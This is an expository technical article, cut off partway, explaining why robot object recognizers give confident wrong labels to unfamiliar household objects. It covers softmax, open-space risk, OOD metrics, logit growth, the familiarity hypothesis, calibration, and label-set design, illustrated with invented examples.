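# Confident misclassification of unfamiliar household objects by robot perception networks

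## What a robot's object recognizer reports, and what makes an object unknown to it

A robot's object recognizer is the software that assigns category names to the things in front of its camera. A home robot depends on those names to choose what to pick up, where to put it and what to steer around. Many recognizers pick one name for each object from a fixed list of categories, called the label set. No list covers everything in a house. When an object's category isn't on the list, such a recognizer still returns a listed name, sometimes with a confidence score close to 1, and the rest of the robot's software can't distinguish that answer from a correct one. Two research fields, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, address this error.

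Consider two objects in one flat. On the kitchen counter lies a milk frother, a slim battery-powered handle with a small whisk at its end, and the recognizer's training pictures include nothing of the kind. On the sofa a cat sleeps, curled up, its face and legs hidden. (Both cases are invented, and so are their scores.)

### From a camera frame to a label

Lai, Bo and colleagues (2011), in *A Large-Scale Hierarchical Multi-View RGB-D Object Dataset*, filmed 300 household and office objects, each rotating on a turntable, with a camera that records both colour and depth (an RGB-D camera). The objects fall into 51 categories of food and man-made things, such as coffee mugs, soda cans, flashlights and caps, and include no animals. Eitel, Springenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Robust RGB-D Object Recognition*, trained a neural network on this collection, and its steps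 show how a recognizer turns one frame into one label.

The camera delivers a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, and a person or a program first marks the region that holds a single object. The software scales that region until its longer side measures 256 pixels, extends the shorter side by repeating the border pixels so that the object keeps its proportions, and crops a 227 by 227 square from the result. The square passes through a stack of layers, which apply filters learned in training. The last of these layers outputs the features, a list of numbers that compactly describes how the object looks. Eitel and colleagues use two such stacks, one for colour and one for depth, and merge their features. A final layer then multiplies the features by a table of weights with one row per category. Each row yields a logit, the raw score for its category, so a network with 51 categories produces 51 logits.

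A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If *z*ₖ is the logit of category *k*, its probability is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole label set. Suppose the frother's picture produces a logit of 9 for "flashlight", 5 for "marker" and 0 for each of the other 49 categories. The exponentials are about 8,103 and 148, plus 49 ones, which makes 8,300 in all, so "flashlight" gets 8,103/8,300, or 0.98. The largest softmax probability is the confidence, and software usually displays it beside the label: flashlight, 0.98. The 51 probabilities always add up to 1, with no share left over for an object outside the list. Training does nothing to correct this, since every training picture has a right answer among the 51 and the training procedure only pushes up the probability of that answer.

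The robot then acts on the label. *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild* (Loghmani, Caputo and Vincze, 2017) describes recognition as a proxy for other tasks, such as navigation, manipulation and interaction with users. A planner that receives "flashlight, 0.98" may choose how to grip the object and which drawer to put it in without using the image again.

The network of Eitel and colleagues is a classifier, which takes one region and returns one label. A detector also has to find the objects, so it takes the whole frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a score. Published results can obscure this difference because tests of classifiers often supply the boxes. When Eitel and colleagues moved from the turntable to scenes from kitchens and offices, they used boxes from human annotators to measure recognition alone. A robot in a flat has no annotator, and its detector can miss the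 frother entirely by drawing no box around it, which cannot happen to a classifier that is given the region.

### Unknown categories and unusual views

An object is unknown to a recognizer when its category is missing from the label set. A mug that is new to the robot is still a known object if the label set includes mugs, and a good recognizer should call it a mug. In the turntable test, Eitel and colleagues held back one object from each of the 51 categories, trained the network on the remaining 249 objects, and tested it on the ones they had held back. It named the correct category in 91.3% of cases. Every test object belonged to a known category, so the 91.3% doesn't measure how the network handles unknown objects such as the frother.

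Whether the cat is an unknown object depends on the recognizer's list of labels. None of the tabletop recognizer's 51 categories is "cat", so the cat is unknown to it and every label it can return is wrong. Its top label might be "cap", with high or low confidence. If the same robot had a detector with both "cat" and "cushion" in its label set, the cat would be a known object, even if the detector labeled it "cushion". That error would presumably occur because most of the cats in the detector's training images had visible faces.

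The two mistakes need different repairs. The detector needs more training pictures of cats curled up, half hidden and in bad light, so that it also recognizes them in unusual views. Eitel and colleagues tried a similar remedy for noisy depth images. During training they cut random holes into the depth data, in patterns sampled from real indoor recordings, and average accuracy over six categories in real scenes rose from 79.1% to 82.1%. Accuracy rose most for caps, from 68.5% to 77.4%, but fell for flashlights, from 97.5% to 96.4%. Extra training of this sort would not help the tabletop recognizer with the cat, because its list has no category for cats. Someone has to add one or give the recognizer a way to output "unknown".

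Researchers call a change in how the same categories look a domain shift or covariate shift, and the arrival of new categories a semantic shift. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) define these shifts using probabilities in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. With *X* for the picture and *C* for the category, a covariate shift changes *P*(*X*) but not *P*(*C*|*X*), so different pictures turn up, but a given picture still shows the same thing. A semantic shift changes *P*(*C*|*X*) but not *P*(*X*). Few real cases meet the second condition exactly, since a home with a cat in it also produces pictures that the turntable never did. The distinction still helps identify which of the two problems one is facing.

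Domain shift alone can greatly reduce accuracy, even on known objects. Loghmani and colleagues used a mobile robot to film objects from the same 51 categories around a room, with changing light and viewpoints, clutter, and objects hidden behind one another. Five networks that averaged 87.2% accuracy on the turntable pictures averaged 28.1% on the robot's pictures. Accuracy fell partly because some objects were far from the camera. TU Wien's *ARID* page, which documents the robot's pictures, gives dry batteries and glue sticks as examples of objects that may fill only a few pixels of the frame.

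The two repairs can also conflict. Wang and colleagues point to a tension between being robust to a covariate shift and detecting it. A network that flags everything unusual will flag the curled-up cat, even though "cat" is on its list. But if it has learned to ignore unusual looks, it may miss the differences that mark the frother as something new.

### The closed-set assumption and its two alternatives

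The 51-way softmax rests on the closed-set assumption that every object the recognizer will process belongs to a category in its label set. Lai and colleagues state this as part of the task: "The possible labels that can be assigned are known ahead of time." According to *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of the field, a closed-set classifier divides the entire feature space among the known categories, so it has to assign an unknown object to one of them. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* likewise attributes such errors to the closed-set design, which forces a choice among known classes.

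Open-set recognition drops the assumption that every object belongs to a known class. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally stated the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They distinguish classification, which discriminates within a given set of classes, from recognition, which has to pick out some classes in a much larger space of things it does not recognize. An open-set recognizer therefore can't simply return the most likely class for every object. It must name known objects correctly and reject unknown ones.

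Their example is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds by drawing a flat boundary through the feature space. Everything on the dogs' side counts as "dog", without limit, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. A raccoon falls on that side and becomes a dog. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training examples open space, and they measure the danger of labelling it with the open-space risk:

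*R*ₒ(*f*) = ∫ₒ *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ₛ *f*(*x*) d*x*.

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the recognizer accepts the category and 0 elsewhere, *O* is the open space, and *S* is a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. The fraction is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. If the recognizer returns "flashlight" over 50 units of feature space and only 5 of those units are near training flashlights, the risk is 45/50, or 0.9. If the accepted region shrinks to 10 units that still include those 5, the risk falls to 0.5. If it shrinks further, the recognizer starts to reject oddly shaped flashlights, so Scheirer and colleagues minimize the open-space risk together with the ordinary error on the training data.

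The formula is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting errors in a kitchen. It gives every point of open space the same weight, although a household robot sees only real objects, such as frothers and cats, and never random points. It also leaves out how often each class occurs. Scheirer and colleagues present it as one of several possible definitions.

They also define a measure of how open a problem is, which depends on the numbers of categories and on nothing in the recognizer:

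openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories / (test categories + target categories)).

If a recognizer trains on 51 categories and has to identify those 51, openness is 0 when the home contains only those categories. If the home contains 200 categories, openness is 1 − √(102/251), or about 36%. With 1,000 categories, it rises to 69%.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. For a household recognizer, these are mostly objects of unknown categories, so the goal is nearly the same as in open-set recognition. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a software collection that runs 35 methods on common tests, find that the two differ only in how researchers test them. An open-set test splits one dataset, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe as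 training on *K* of *N* categories and then testing on all *N*. With the tabletop objects, researchers might train on 41 categories and hold back 10, using the same turntable and camera for both groups. For an OOD test, they would train on all 51 and take the unknown objects from another collection, such as cat photographs from the web.

In the OOD test, a method can succeed by detecting a change in the camera or background, even if it is not sensitive to cats at all. Yang and colleagues report this criticism of early OOD tests and note that recent work focuses on harder examples. The open-set test avoids this shortcut, but it uses a network with only 41 categories, so it doesn't test the network that will run on the robot. In practice, the choice of field matters less than the choice of test objects. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods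 that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

A test's difficulty depends largely on how closely its unknown objects resemble known ones. The frother is a near unknown, an unknown object that resembles a known category, here "flashlight". The cat is a far unknown for the tabletop recognizer because it resembles none of its 51 known categories. Yang and colleagues sort whole datasets in a similar way. Their far sets differ from the training pictures in both style and content. For example, one far set for a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles consists of handwritten digits. Few things in a home differ that much from a recognizer's training pictures, so a good result on far sets is weak evidence that the recognizer will handle unknown household objects well.

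### Counting the errors, and what they cost

To reject anything, the recognizer needs a rejection score, a number computed for each object and compared with a threshold. The simplest candidate is the confidence itself: accept the label if the confidence reaches 0.80, say, and otherwise report "unknown". Two errors are then possible. A false acceptance gives an unknown object a known label; a false rejection reports a known object as unknown. Suppose a trial in the flat uses 100 known and 40 unknown objects, with this outcome:

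| | Label accepted | Reported as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 known objects | 90 | 10 |
| 40 unknown objects | 12 | 28 |

The false rejection rate is 10/100, or 10%, and the false acceptance rate is 12/40, or 30%. Moving the threshold trades one for the other, so a comparison between two recognizers has to fix something. FPR95 fixes the treatment of known objects: set the threshold so that the recognizer accepts 95% of them, and count the share of unknown objects that it accepts as well. If the threshold has to drop to 0.65 before 95 of the 100 known objects pass, and 18 of the 40 unknown ones now pass too, FPR95 is 18/40, or 45%. Lower is better. (The letters stand for "false positive rate"; a "positive" here is an object that the recognizer treats as known.)

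AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of known objects accepted against the share of unknown ones accepted, doesn't require choosing a threshold. Yang and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a random known object scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. In an example with four known objects, at confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three unknown ones, at 0.98 (the frother), 0.70 (the cat) and 0.40, there are twelve pairs of a known and an unknown object. The known object at 0.99 scores higher than all three unknown ones, those at 0.95 and 0.90 each score higher than two, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than one. The known object therefore scores higher in 8 of the 12 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.67. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1. AUROC is convenient for ranking methods, but it averages over thresholds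 that no robot would use.

Neither measure captures the error when the detector labels the cat a cushion. The cat is a known object in that trial, so if its score clears the threshold, it counts as correctly accepted despite the wrong label. That mistake shows up only in the ordinary accuracy on known objects. If the detector instead reports the cat as unknown, that counts as a false rejection, even though the result is fine for the cat.

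The rates also don't measure how serious each error is. If the robot mistakes the frother for a flashlight while tidying up, it puts it in the wrong drawer and somebody spends a few minutes looking for it. If it reports a real flashlight as unknown, it leaves the flashlight out or asks its owner about it. These errors are about equally serious, and since a home presumably contains more familiar objects than strange ones, a threshold that produces many needless questions may well be the worse choice. For the cat, wrongly accepting a label is the more serious error. A robot that accepts "cap" or "cushion" may close its gripper on a living animal, whereas one that wrongly rejects a real cushion just leaves it where it was.

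The recognizer cannot determine which of these cases it is in, because the object's true category is what is in doubt. Designers can only base the penalty for an error on what the robot does have, the label and the action it is about to take. For example, the label "cushion" calls for a stricter threshold before a firm grip than before driving past at a distance. The formal statement by Scheirer and colleagues accommodates this by allowing a hard limit on one kind of error, such as a maximum false acceptance rate, while the recognizer keeps other errors as low as it can within that limit.

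## Why a network gives an unknown object a confident known label

Softmax divides all of its probability among the listed categories, so a known label always ranks first, even for an object that fits none of them. This alone doesn't make the label confident, because a recognizer with 51 categories could give each one a probability of about 0.02, and a confidence threshold would then flag the object. In practice, the top category often gets nearly all of the probability, as "flashlight" did for the frother.

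### What the confidence measures

Suppose a recognizer has only three categories: cushion, shoe and mug. Given a picture of a curled-up cat, an unknown object, it outputs logits of 9 for cushion, 4 for shoe and 3 for mug. The exponentials of these logits are about 8,103, 55 and 20, so cushion gets a softmax probability of about 0.991, its share of their total.

Logits of 18, 13 and 12 also give 0.991. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(*z*ₖ):

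*p*ₖ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(−(*z*ₖ − *z*ⱼ))).

Only the gaps between logits remain. Here they are 5 and 6, so the confidence is 1/(1 + 0.0067 + 0.0025), or 0.991, wherever the three logits lie. Logits of −1, −6 and −7 would give it too. If a high logit means that a picture fits a category well, then a picture that fits "cushion" superbly and a picture that fits nothing, but fits "cushion" least badly, can get the same confidence. (Some rejection scores keep the size of the logits for this reason.)

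The same point holds in terms of probability. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, describe what a closed-set classifier models as the probability of a label given the picture and given that the label is one of the familiar categories. The second condition matters a great deal:

*P*(cushion | picture) = *P*(cushion | picture, known object) × *P*(known object | picture).

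Softmax estimates only the first factor on the right, the probability that the object is a cushion given that it is a cushion, a shoe or a mug. Suppose someone looking at the object on the sofa can make out an ear and puts the chance that it is any of the three at 2%. The probability of "cushion" is then 0.991 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Software that displays 0.991 beside the label in effect sets the second factor to 1.

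Confidence is still somewhat lower on average for unknown objects, because their logits tend to lie closer together. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on new pictures of those ten categories and 0.76 on pictures of a hundred other categories, such as rockets, wolves and camels. But the individual scores overlapped so much that a threshold accepting 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted about 72% of the unfamiliar ones (the FPR95). *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* had similarly concluded in 2015 that a threshold on the softmax probability improves open-set recognition somewhat but does not solve it.

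### What training adds

Networks of this kind usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for each training picture is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct category. Suppose a picture of a real cushion gets logits of 9, 4 and 3, with the 9 for "cushion". The label is already right, and the loss is only 0.0092. If the network doubles all three logits to 18, 8 and 6, the label stays the same, but the confidence rises to 0.99995 and the loss falls to 0.00005. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers it further.

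Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, treat the logits as a vector whose direction determines the label and whose length determines how close the confidence comes to 1. They prove that multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 never lowers the top category's confidence. On pictures that the network already classifies correctly, lengthening the vector lowers the loss without changing the label.

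The network uses the same weights to compute logits for pictures of cats and pictures of cushions, so this growth in the logits can spread to pictures it never trained on. Wei and colleagues tracked the average length of the logit vector while a network learned the same ten categories of animals and vehicles. The length grew for known pictures and also for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. They show one known and one unknown picture side by side, and the network's confidence was 1.0 for both.

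They then removed the incentive by dividing each logit vector by its length before computing the loss, so only its direction affected the loss. The same two pictures now got 0.66 and 0.14 (an even split over ten categories would be 0.10). Averaged over six collections of unknown pictures, FPR95 fell from 49.5% to 15.7%, which is good evidence that growing logits cause much of the overconfidence in that test. They don't cause all of it, because with a hundred known categories the average fell only from 79.8% to 58.5%, and FPR95 on one of the six collections, photographs of places, fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%.

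Part of what remains comes from the training pictures, which all have a correct answer in the label set. No output for a cat can raise the loss, because no training picture shows a cat with the answer "none of these". (Adding an extra category for everything else supplies such pictures, with difficulties of its own.)

The lack of such pictures also affects the features the network learns. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, argues that training for classification should strip a picture down to the minimum needed to name its category. Naming one of *k* categories takes log₂ *k* bits, rounded up, so cushion, shoe and mug need two bits and the 51 tabletop categories need six. A real network surely keeps more than that, but the difference between fur and woven fabric does not help to tell cushions from shoes and mugs, so training does not push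 the network to represent it.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, because the task had not required the network to separate the two animals. A rejection score based on distance from the training features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A person could easily tell the dogs from the cats, and a network trained with both labels presumably could too.

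A more sophisticated score might detect differences that a simple distance misses. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features of both known and unknown objects. A real rejection method could not be trained this way, because it would not have examples of the unknown objects beforehand. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate known from unknown pictures in the harder collections when tested with four networks that had learned a thousand categories. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any score computed from those features. That claim is slightly too strong, because their oracle draws only flat boundaries and a more flexible classifier might do better. Garrepalli, who used the same kind of test, concluded that both the features and the scores need improvement.

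### Confidence far from the training pictures

For a large family of networks, confidence rises as pictures become less like anything in the training data, at least at extreme distances from that data. Hein and colleagues proved this for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. The proof also covers networks with the convolutional and pooling layers common in image recognizers.

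Such a network is piecewise linear. Its input space, in which every picture is a point with one coordinate per pixel value, divides into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within one region the same units are switched on throughout, so the whole network reduces to a single formula,

*f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*,

where *f*(*x*) is the list of logits, *V* is a table with one row per category and *a* is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no region's table contains two identical rows, a condition that an ordinarily trained network will almost certainly meet. Then for almost every input *x*, and for any ε > 0 however small, there is a factor α such that the network's confidence on α*x* is at least 1 − ε. As α grows without limit, the confidence tends to 1.

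The proof follows a ray, the line of points α*x* as α increases. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so a ray that has left a region can't enter it again. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one for good. There, each logit is a straight line in α:

*f*ₖ(α*x*) = α(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ,

where *v*ₖ is category *k*'s row of *V*. Because the rows differ, one category has a steeper line than all the others for almost every direction of *x*. Its lead grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

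Suppose the three lines in the last region are 0.5α for cushion, 0.3α + 2 for shoe and 0.1α + 1 for mug. At α = 10 the logits are 5, 5 and 2, and the confidence is only 0.49. At α = 30 they are 15, 11 and 4, and the confidence in cushion is 0.98. At α = 50 cushion leads shoe by 8 and its confidence is 0.9997, even though the input has moved further from the training data.

Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which do not behave this way. Each logit in these networks is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every function is close to zero, so the logits approach zero and each of three categories gets a probability of about one third.

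The theorem explains less about the cat than it may seem to. Multiplying a picture by α makes it brighter, and pixel values have a maximum. A mid-grey pixel reaches it at α = 2. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks gave it 99.9% confidence. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, this took a median factor of 8.1, far outside the range of a valid image. When they cut the values back to the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the noise images still got more than 95% confidence from each of the four networks they had trained in the ordinary way. The effect therefore exists within real pixel limits, but a camera in a living room does not record saturated noise. (Many newer recognizers also use transformer layers, which are not piecewise linear, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.)

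The same experiments suggest that the cat needs a different explanation. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and retrained the network with a penalty for confident answers on them. Mean confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten categories, and on house numbers it fell from 0.80 to 0.33. It stayed at 0.76 on photographs of the hundred other categories, and a household robot will see ordinary unlisted things like these.

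### The familiarity hypothesis

Like a cushion, a curled-up cat on a sofa has a rounded outline, a soft surface and the sofa behind it. The familiarity hypothesis, which Enevoldsen and colleagues credit to Dietterich and Guyer (2022), holds that rejection scores from an ordinary classifier work mainly by detecting that familiar features like these are absent, and hardly at all by detecting that new ones are present.

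A network can give an unknown object a confident known label because each logit is a weighted sum of features, and each feature responds to some pattern in the picture. As an example with invented numbers, suppose four features count towards "cushion", and the logits for "shoe" and "mug" stay at 4 and 3 throughout.

| Object | Rounded outline | Soft texture | Stitched seam | Sofa behind it | Logit for "cushion" | Confidence |
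|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushion in full view | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 0.9995 |
| Curled-up cat | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0.991 |
| Cushion half under a blanket | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.84 |

The cat scores 9, losing 3 points for the missing seam. A visible ear or tail tip would not change this score, because the network has no feature for ears or tails that could count against "cushion". The half-covered cushion, a known object, scores lower than the cat, so any threshold that accepts the cushion also accepts the cat.

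The two researchers who proposed the hypothesis looked for this pattern inside trained networks. In a network trained on six of ten animal and vehicle categories, pictures of the known categories pushed about ten features above a fixed activation level on average, while pictures of the other four pushed only about six above it. The researchers then tested which features were responsible. They trained a network on eight categories, including dogs, boats and dining tables, and held back seven, including cats, sofas and bottles. To find the features that respond to an object and not to its background, they blurred the object in each picture of a known category and recorded which features changed. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the top logit for each of 857 pictures of unknown objects.

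Nearly all the variation in the top logit came from features that respond to a known object and count in its favour. In the picture with the lowest top logit, weak responses from these features lowered the logit by 6.2 points compared with an average picture of the same category. Features that normally respond little to that category and count against it lowered the logit by another 1.1 points, and all other features together by less than 0.2. In the confident errors, which were the unknown objects with the highest logits, the features that count in a known object's favour responded more strongly than they did for an average known object.

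The logit is a sum over features, so some features had to account for the drop. The experiment identifies which ones, but only for a single network with eight known categories. A prediction made in advance is a stronger test. If the score depends on familiar features, hiding part of a known object should make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. This implies that many known objects would be wrongly rejected as unknown in a home, where things lie under blankets and behind each other.

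A second prediction was that a network with more varied features would better separate unknown objects from known ones. The proposers trained one network on ten categories and another on the same ten plus 80 more. They computed the rejection score for both networks from the ten original logits and tested with ten further categories that neither network had learned. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89 with the extra training categories, presumably because they forced the network to build more specific features, which an unknown object is less likely to activate by accident.

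They also predicted that small, deliberate changes to the pixels could easily raise the logit of some known category. Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed this on a small network with 20 known categories. But when they altered every picture this way, the logits rose for both known and unknown objects, and the objects' ranking stayed mostly the same.

The hypothesis predicts that a score will fall when familiar features are missing, so it doesn't predict a fall for unknown objects that closely resemble known ones. The dogs that Li and colleagues showed to their network, for example, activated much the same features as cats. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confuse unknown categories with very similar known ones at high confidence. The frother, with its slim handle, is a likely example.

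Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, accept that the hypothesis describes existing methods and try to design one that it doesn't describe. They use a type of network whose whole computation on a given picture reduces to one linear map, which summarizes what the network responded to. Their novelty score measures the angle between this map and the picture. A wide angle means that much of the picture, perhaps including a cat's ear, played no part in the computation. They add this score to an ordinary familiarity score.

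In the tests, each network learns one normal category and has to flag everything else. With rockets as the normal category, the familiarity score alone missed many airplanes because their features lie close to those of rockets. Across three collections, the added score cut missed anomalies by about 40%. Each threshold was chosen with knowledge of the right answers, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a deployed system. AUROC rose only modestly on one mixed collection, from 89.4% to 91.1%, and fell from 90.8% to 90.5% on a collection of cars. Still, it seems that designers can partly correct ordinary classifiers' reliance on familiarity.

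Current systems still treat small logits as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes one that labels species and activities in images. The system uses a further model to combine two signals computed from the logits with an estimate of how probable the whole image is.

### Why calibration on known objects does not cure the error

A recognizer is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 95% of the labels it gives with confidence 0.95 are right. Networks trained with cross-entropy are often overconfident even on known objects. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number *T*, the temperature, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a set of known objects kept out of training.

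This repair brings confidence closer to accuracy for known objects. For the three objects on the sofa, a temperature of 2 changes the confidences from 0.9995, 0.991 and 0.84 to 0.97, 0.88 and 0.63. The cat, at 0.88, still ranks above the half-covered cushion, so no threshold can reject the cat and keep the cushion. Changing the temperature can alter the ranking of two objects only when the label set has more than two categories, and even then the procedure does not optimize for separating known objects from unknown ones. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem also holds at any fixed temperature, because dividing the logits by *T* makes the lines less steep but the steepest still outgrows the rest, so the confidence still tends to 1.

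Even perfect calibration on known objects does not show how reliable a network's confidence is on unknown ones. Suppose 500 known objects get a confidence of about 0.95 and 475 of their labels are right, as calibration requires. In the flat, 40 unknown objects get the same confidence and all 40 labels are wrong, so 475 of 540 labels are right, or 88%. With 120 unknown objects, the figure drops to 77%. The recognizer displays 0.95 in every case, and the calibration set could not have revealed the problem because it contained no unknown objects. In the formula with two factors, calibration improves the estimate of the first and leaves out the second. Dietterich's lecture series *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the same distinction, placing calibrated probabilities under "closed world" and the detection of novel categories under "open world".

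A well-calibrated network can also correctly give a known object low confidence. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which known label applies from uncertainty about whether any does, and show that confidence-based methods do not separate the two. A plush slipper is a shoe, but from above it may look so much like a small cushion that the correct confidence for "shoe" is 0.55. A threshold of 0.80 then rejects the slipper and accepts the cat, even at its reduced confidence of 0.88. Further calibration on known objects would not lift the slipper above the threshold, because its picture is ambiguous between two known categories.

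If the network is instead calibrated on a mixture of known and unknown objects, the correction depends on the mixture. A correction fitted to a trial with 40 unknown objects will be too mild for a home with 120, and one fitted to frothers may do little for cats. Some such choice is unavoidable, because Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter. For a household robot, someone has to make those assumptions by considering what people keep in their homes and which of those things are missing from the label set.

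## Choosing the list of categories, and why a longer list does not remove the error

A designer who chooses the label set also decides which objects will be unknown. The frother is unknown to the tabletop recognizer only because "milk frother" isn't one of its 51 categories. The designer could try to fix this by listing everything in one particular home, adding a catch-all category, or using a recognizer that accepts any word as a category.

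### Listing everything in one home

Song, Zhang and Xiao (2015), in *Robot In a Room*, argue that a household robot doesn't need to recognize every object in the world, because it stays in one home, which holds a finite set of objects and gains new ones slowly. In their plan, the robot spends its first few hours filming the rooms. Workers hired online then label the objects in a selection of frames, which takes about an hour and costs about $100 for a typical apartment. A subscription of perhaps $10 a month pays for labelling new objects.

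Their prototype carries four RGB-D cameras on a wheeled base. It moves 30 centimetres, turns two full circles and moves again, and software assembles the frames into a 3D map. The software stores each movable object as a cloud of 3D points, with a description of the texture around each point. When the robot later films the room, the software works out the robot's position from things that can't move, such as walls, removes them from the picture and compares what remains with the stored objects. Unlike a softmax classifier, this procedure can leave a region unlabelled if it matches none of them. If the unlabelled region is large, the software sends the picture to the human workers.

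Song and colleagues tested the method in a kitchen in an office building, a professor's office, a tea area and a meeting place, each with between 29 and 329 labelled objects. Between the scan and the test, they moved some objects and brought in new ones. For comparison, an existing labelling program trained on pictures of other rooms gave the right category to 6.7% of pixels. After retraining on the scans of these four places, it reached 86.2%, a strong argument for scanning. The full method labelled 86.6% of pixels correctly, and 96.9% of its answers were right, counting a new object left blank as a right answer.

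New objects hardly affected these figures. When Song and colleagues left them out of the calculation, the share of correct answers rose only from 96.9% to 97.1%. But these are percentages of pixels. In a 640 by 480 pixel frame, a frother that covers 20 by 100 pixels takes up 0.65% of the picture, so software that labeled it a flashlight in every frame would lose less than one percentage point. A count of the new objects that the software left blank would be more informative, but the results don't include one.

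The plan works best for things that stay in the home and keep their shape. Visitors bring bags, walking sticks and sometimes a dog, which were not there during the scan. The cat lives in the flat and is there during the scan, but it moves and changes shape. The scan requires that nothing moves, and Song and colleagues assume for simplicity that there are no deformable objects, such as humans.

New purchases are a subtler problem, because the subscription pays for labelling a new object only after the robot has recognized it as new and reported it. Suppose a flat contains 300 labelled objects and the household brings in two more each week. If the robot mistakes every new object for one it knows, about 100 objects will be missing from the list after a year, and nobody will have had a reason to add them. Scanning is worth $100 because it makes unknown objects much rarer, but the robot still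 has to recognize when an object is new.

### A category for everything else

A designer can also collect pictures of assorted objects, label them all "other" and train the tabletop recognizer on 52 categories instead of 51. This supplies the "none of these" examples that ordinary training lacks. The method is simple to use because "other" competes with the remaining labels in the softmax, so the recognizer can reject an object without a separate threshold.

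What the network learns, though, is to distinguish the pictures in this particular assortment from pictures of the 51 categories. Take again the recognizer for cushions, shoes and mugs, which gave the curled-up cat logits of 9, 4 and 3. If the assortment includes dogs and rabbits, training has probably made fur count towards "other", and the cat might get a logit of 11 for it. "Other" then wins with a probability of 0.88. If the assortment consists of houseplants and kitchen tools, fur has never counted towards anything, the logit for "other" might be 2, and the cat is a cushion with a confidence of 0.99. (These logits are invented.)

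The shape of the category causes a further difficulty. In the final layer, "other" has a single row of weights, *w*ₒ, and a constant, *b*ₒ, just as each known category *k* has *w*ₖ and *b*ₖ. An object with features *x* gets the label "other" where

(*w*ₒ − *w*ₖ) · *x* + *b*ₒ − *b*ₖ > 0 for every known category *k*.

Each of these conditions cuts the feature space with a flat boundary, and the region that satisfies all of them is convex. So if a houseplant and a bunch of keys both fall inside "other", every point on the straight line between them does too, and no point on that line can be classified as a flashlight. But the region outside the known categories is not convex, because it surrounds them on all sides. The earlier layers can learn to rearrange the features until the training pictures fit, but nothing makes them do so for an object missing from those pictures.

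Hein and colleagues found the same limit when training on noise images left their network as confident as before about ordinary unlisted objects. A designer might therefore fill the assortment with objects that closely resemble the known ones, such as electric toothbrushes and hand blenders. That should help with the frother, but the network would probably also reject some slim flashlights. The number of pictures also matters, because cross-entropy training raises the probability of a category that appears often.

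### Recognizers that take any word

Vision-language models seem to make the choice of list unnecessary. They learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures on the internet and consist of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together. To use such a model as a recognizer, someone writes a list of queries, which are category names such as "flashlight", often inside a phrase such as "a photo of a flashlight". The software then compares the picture's vector **a** with each query's vector **b** by cosine similarity,

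cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The query with the highest similarity becomes the label.

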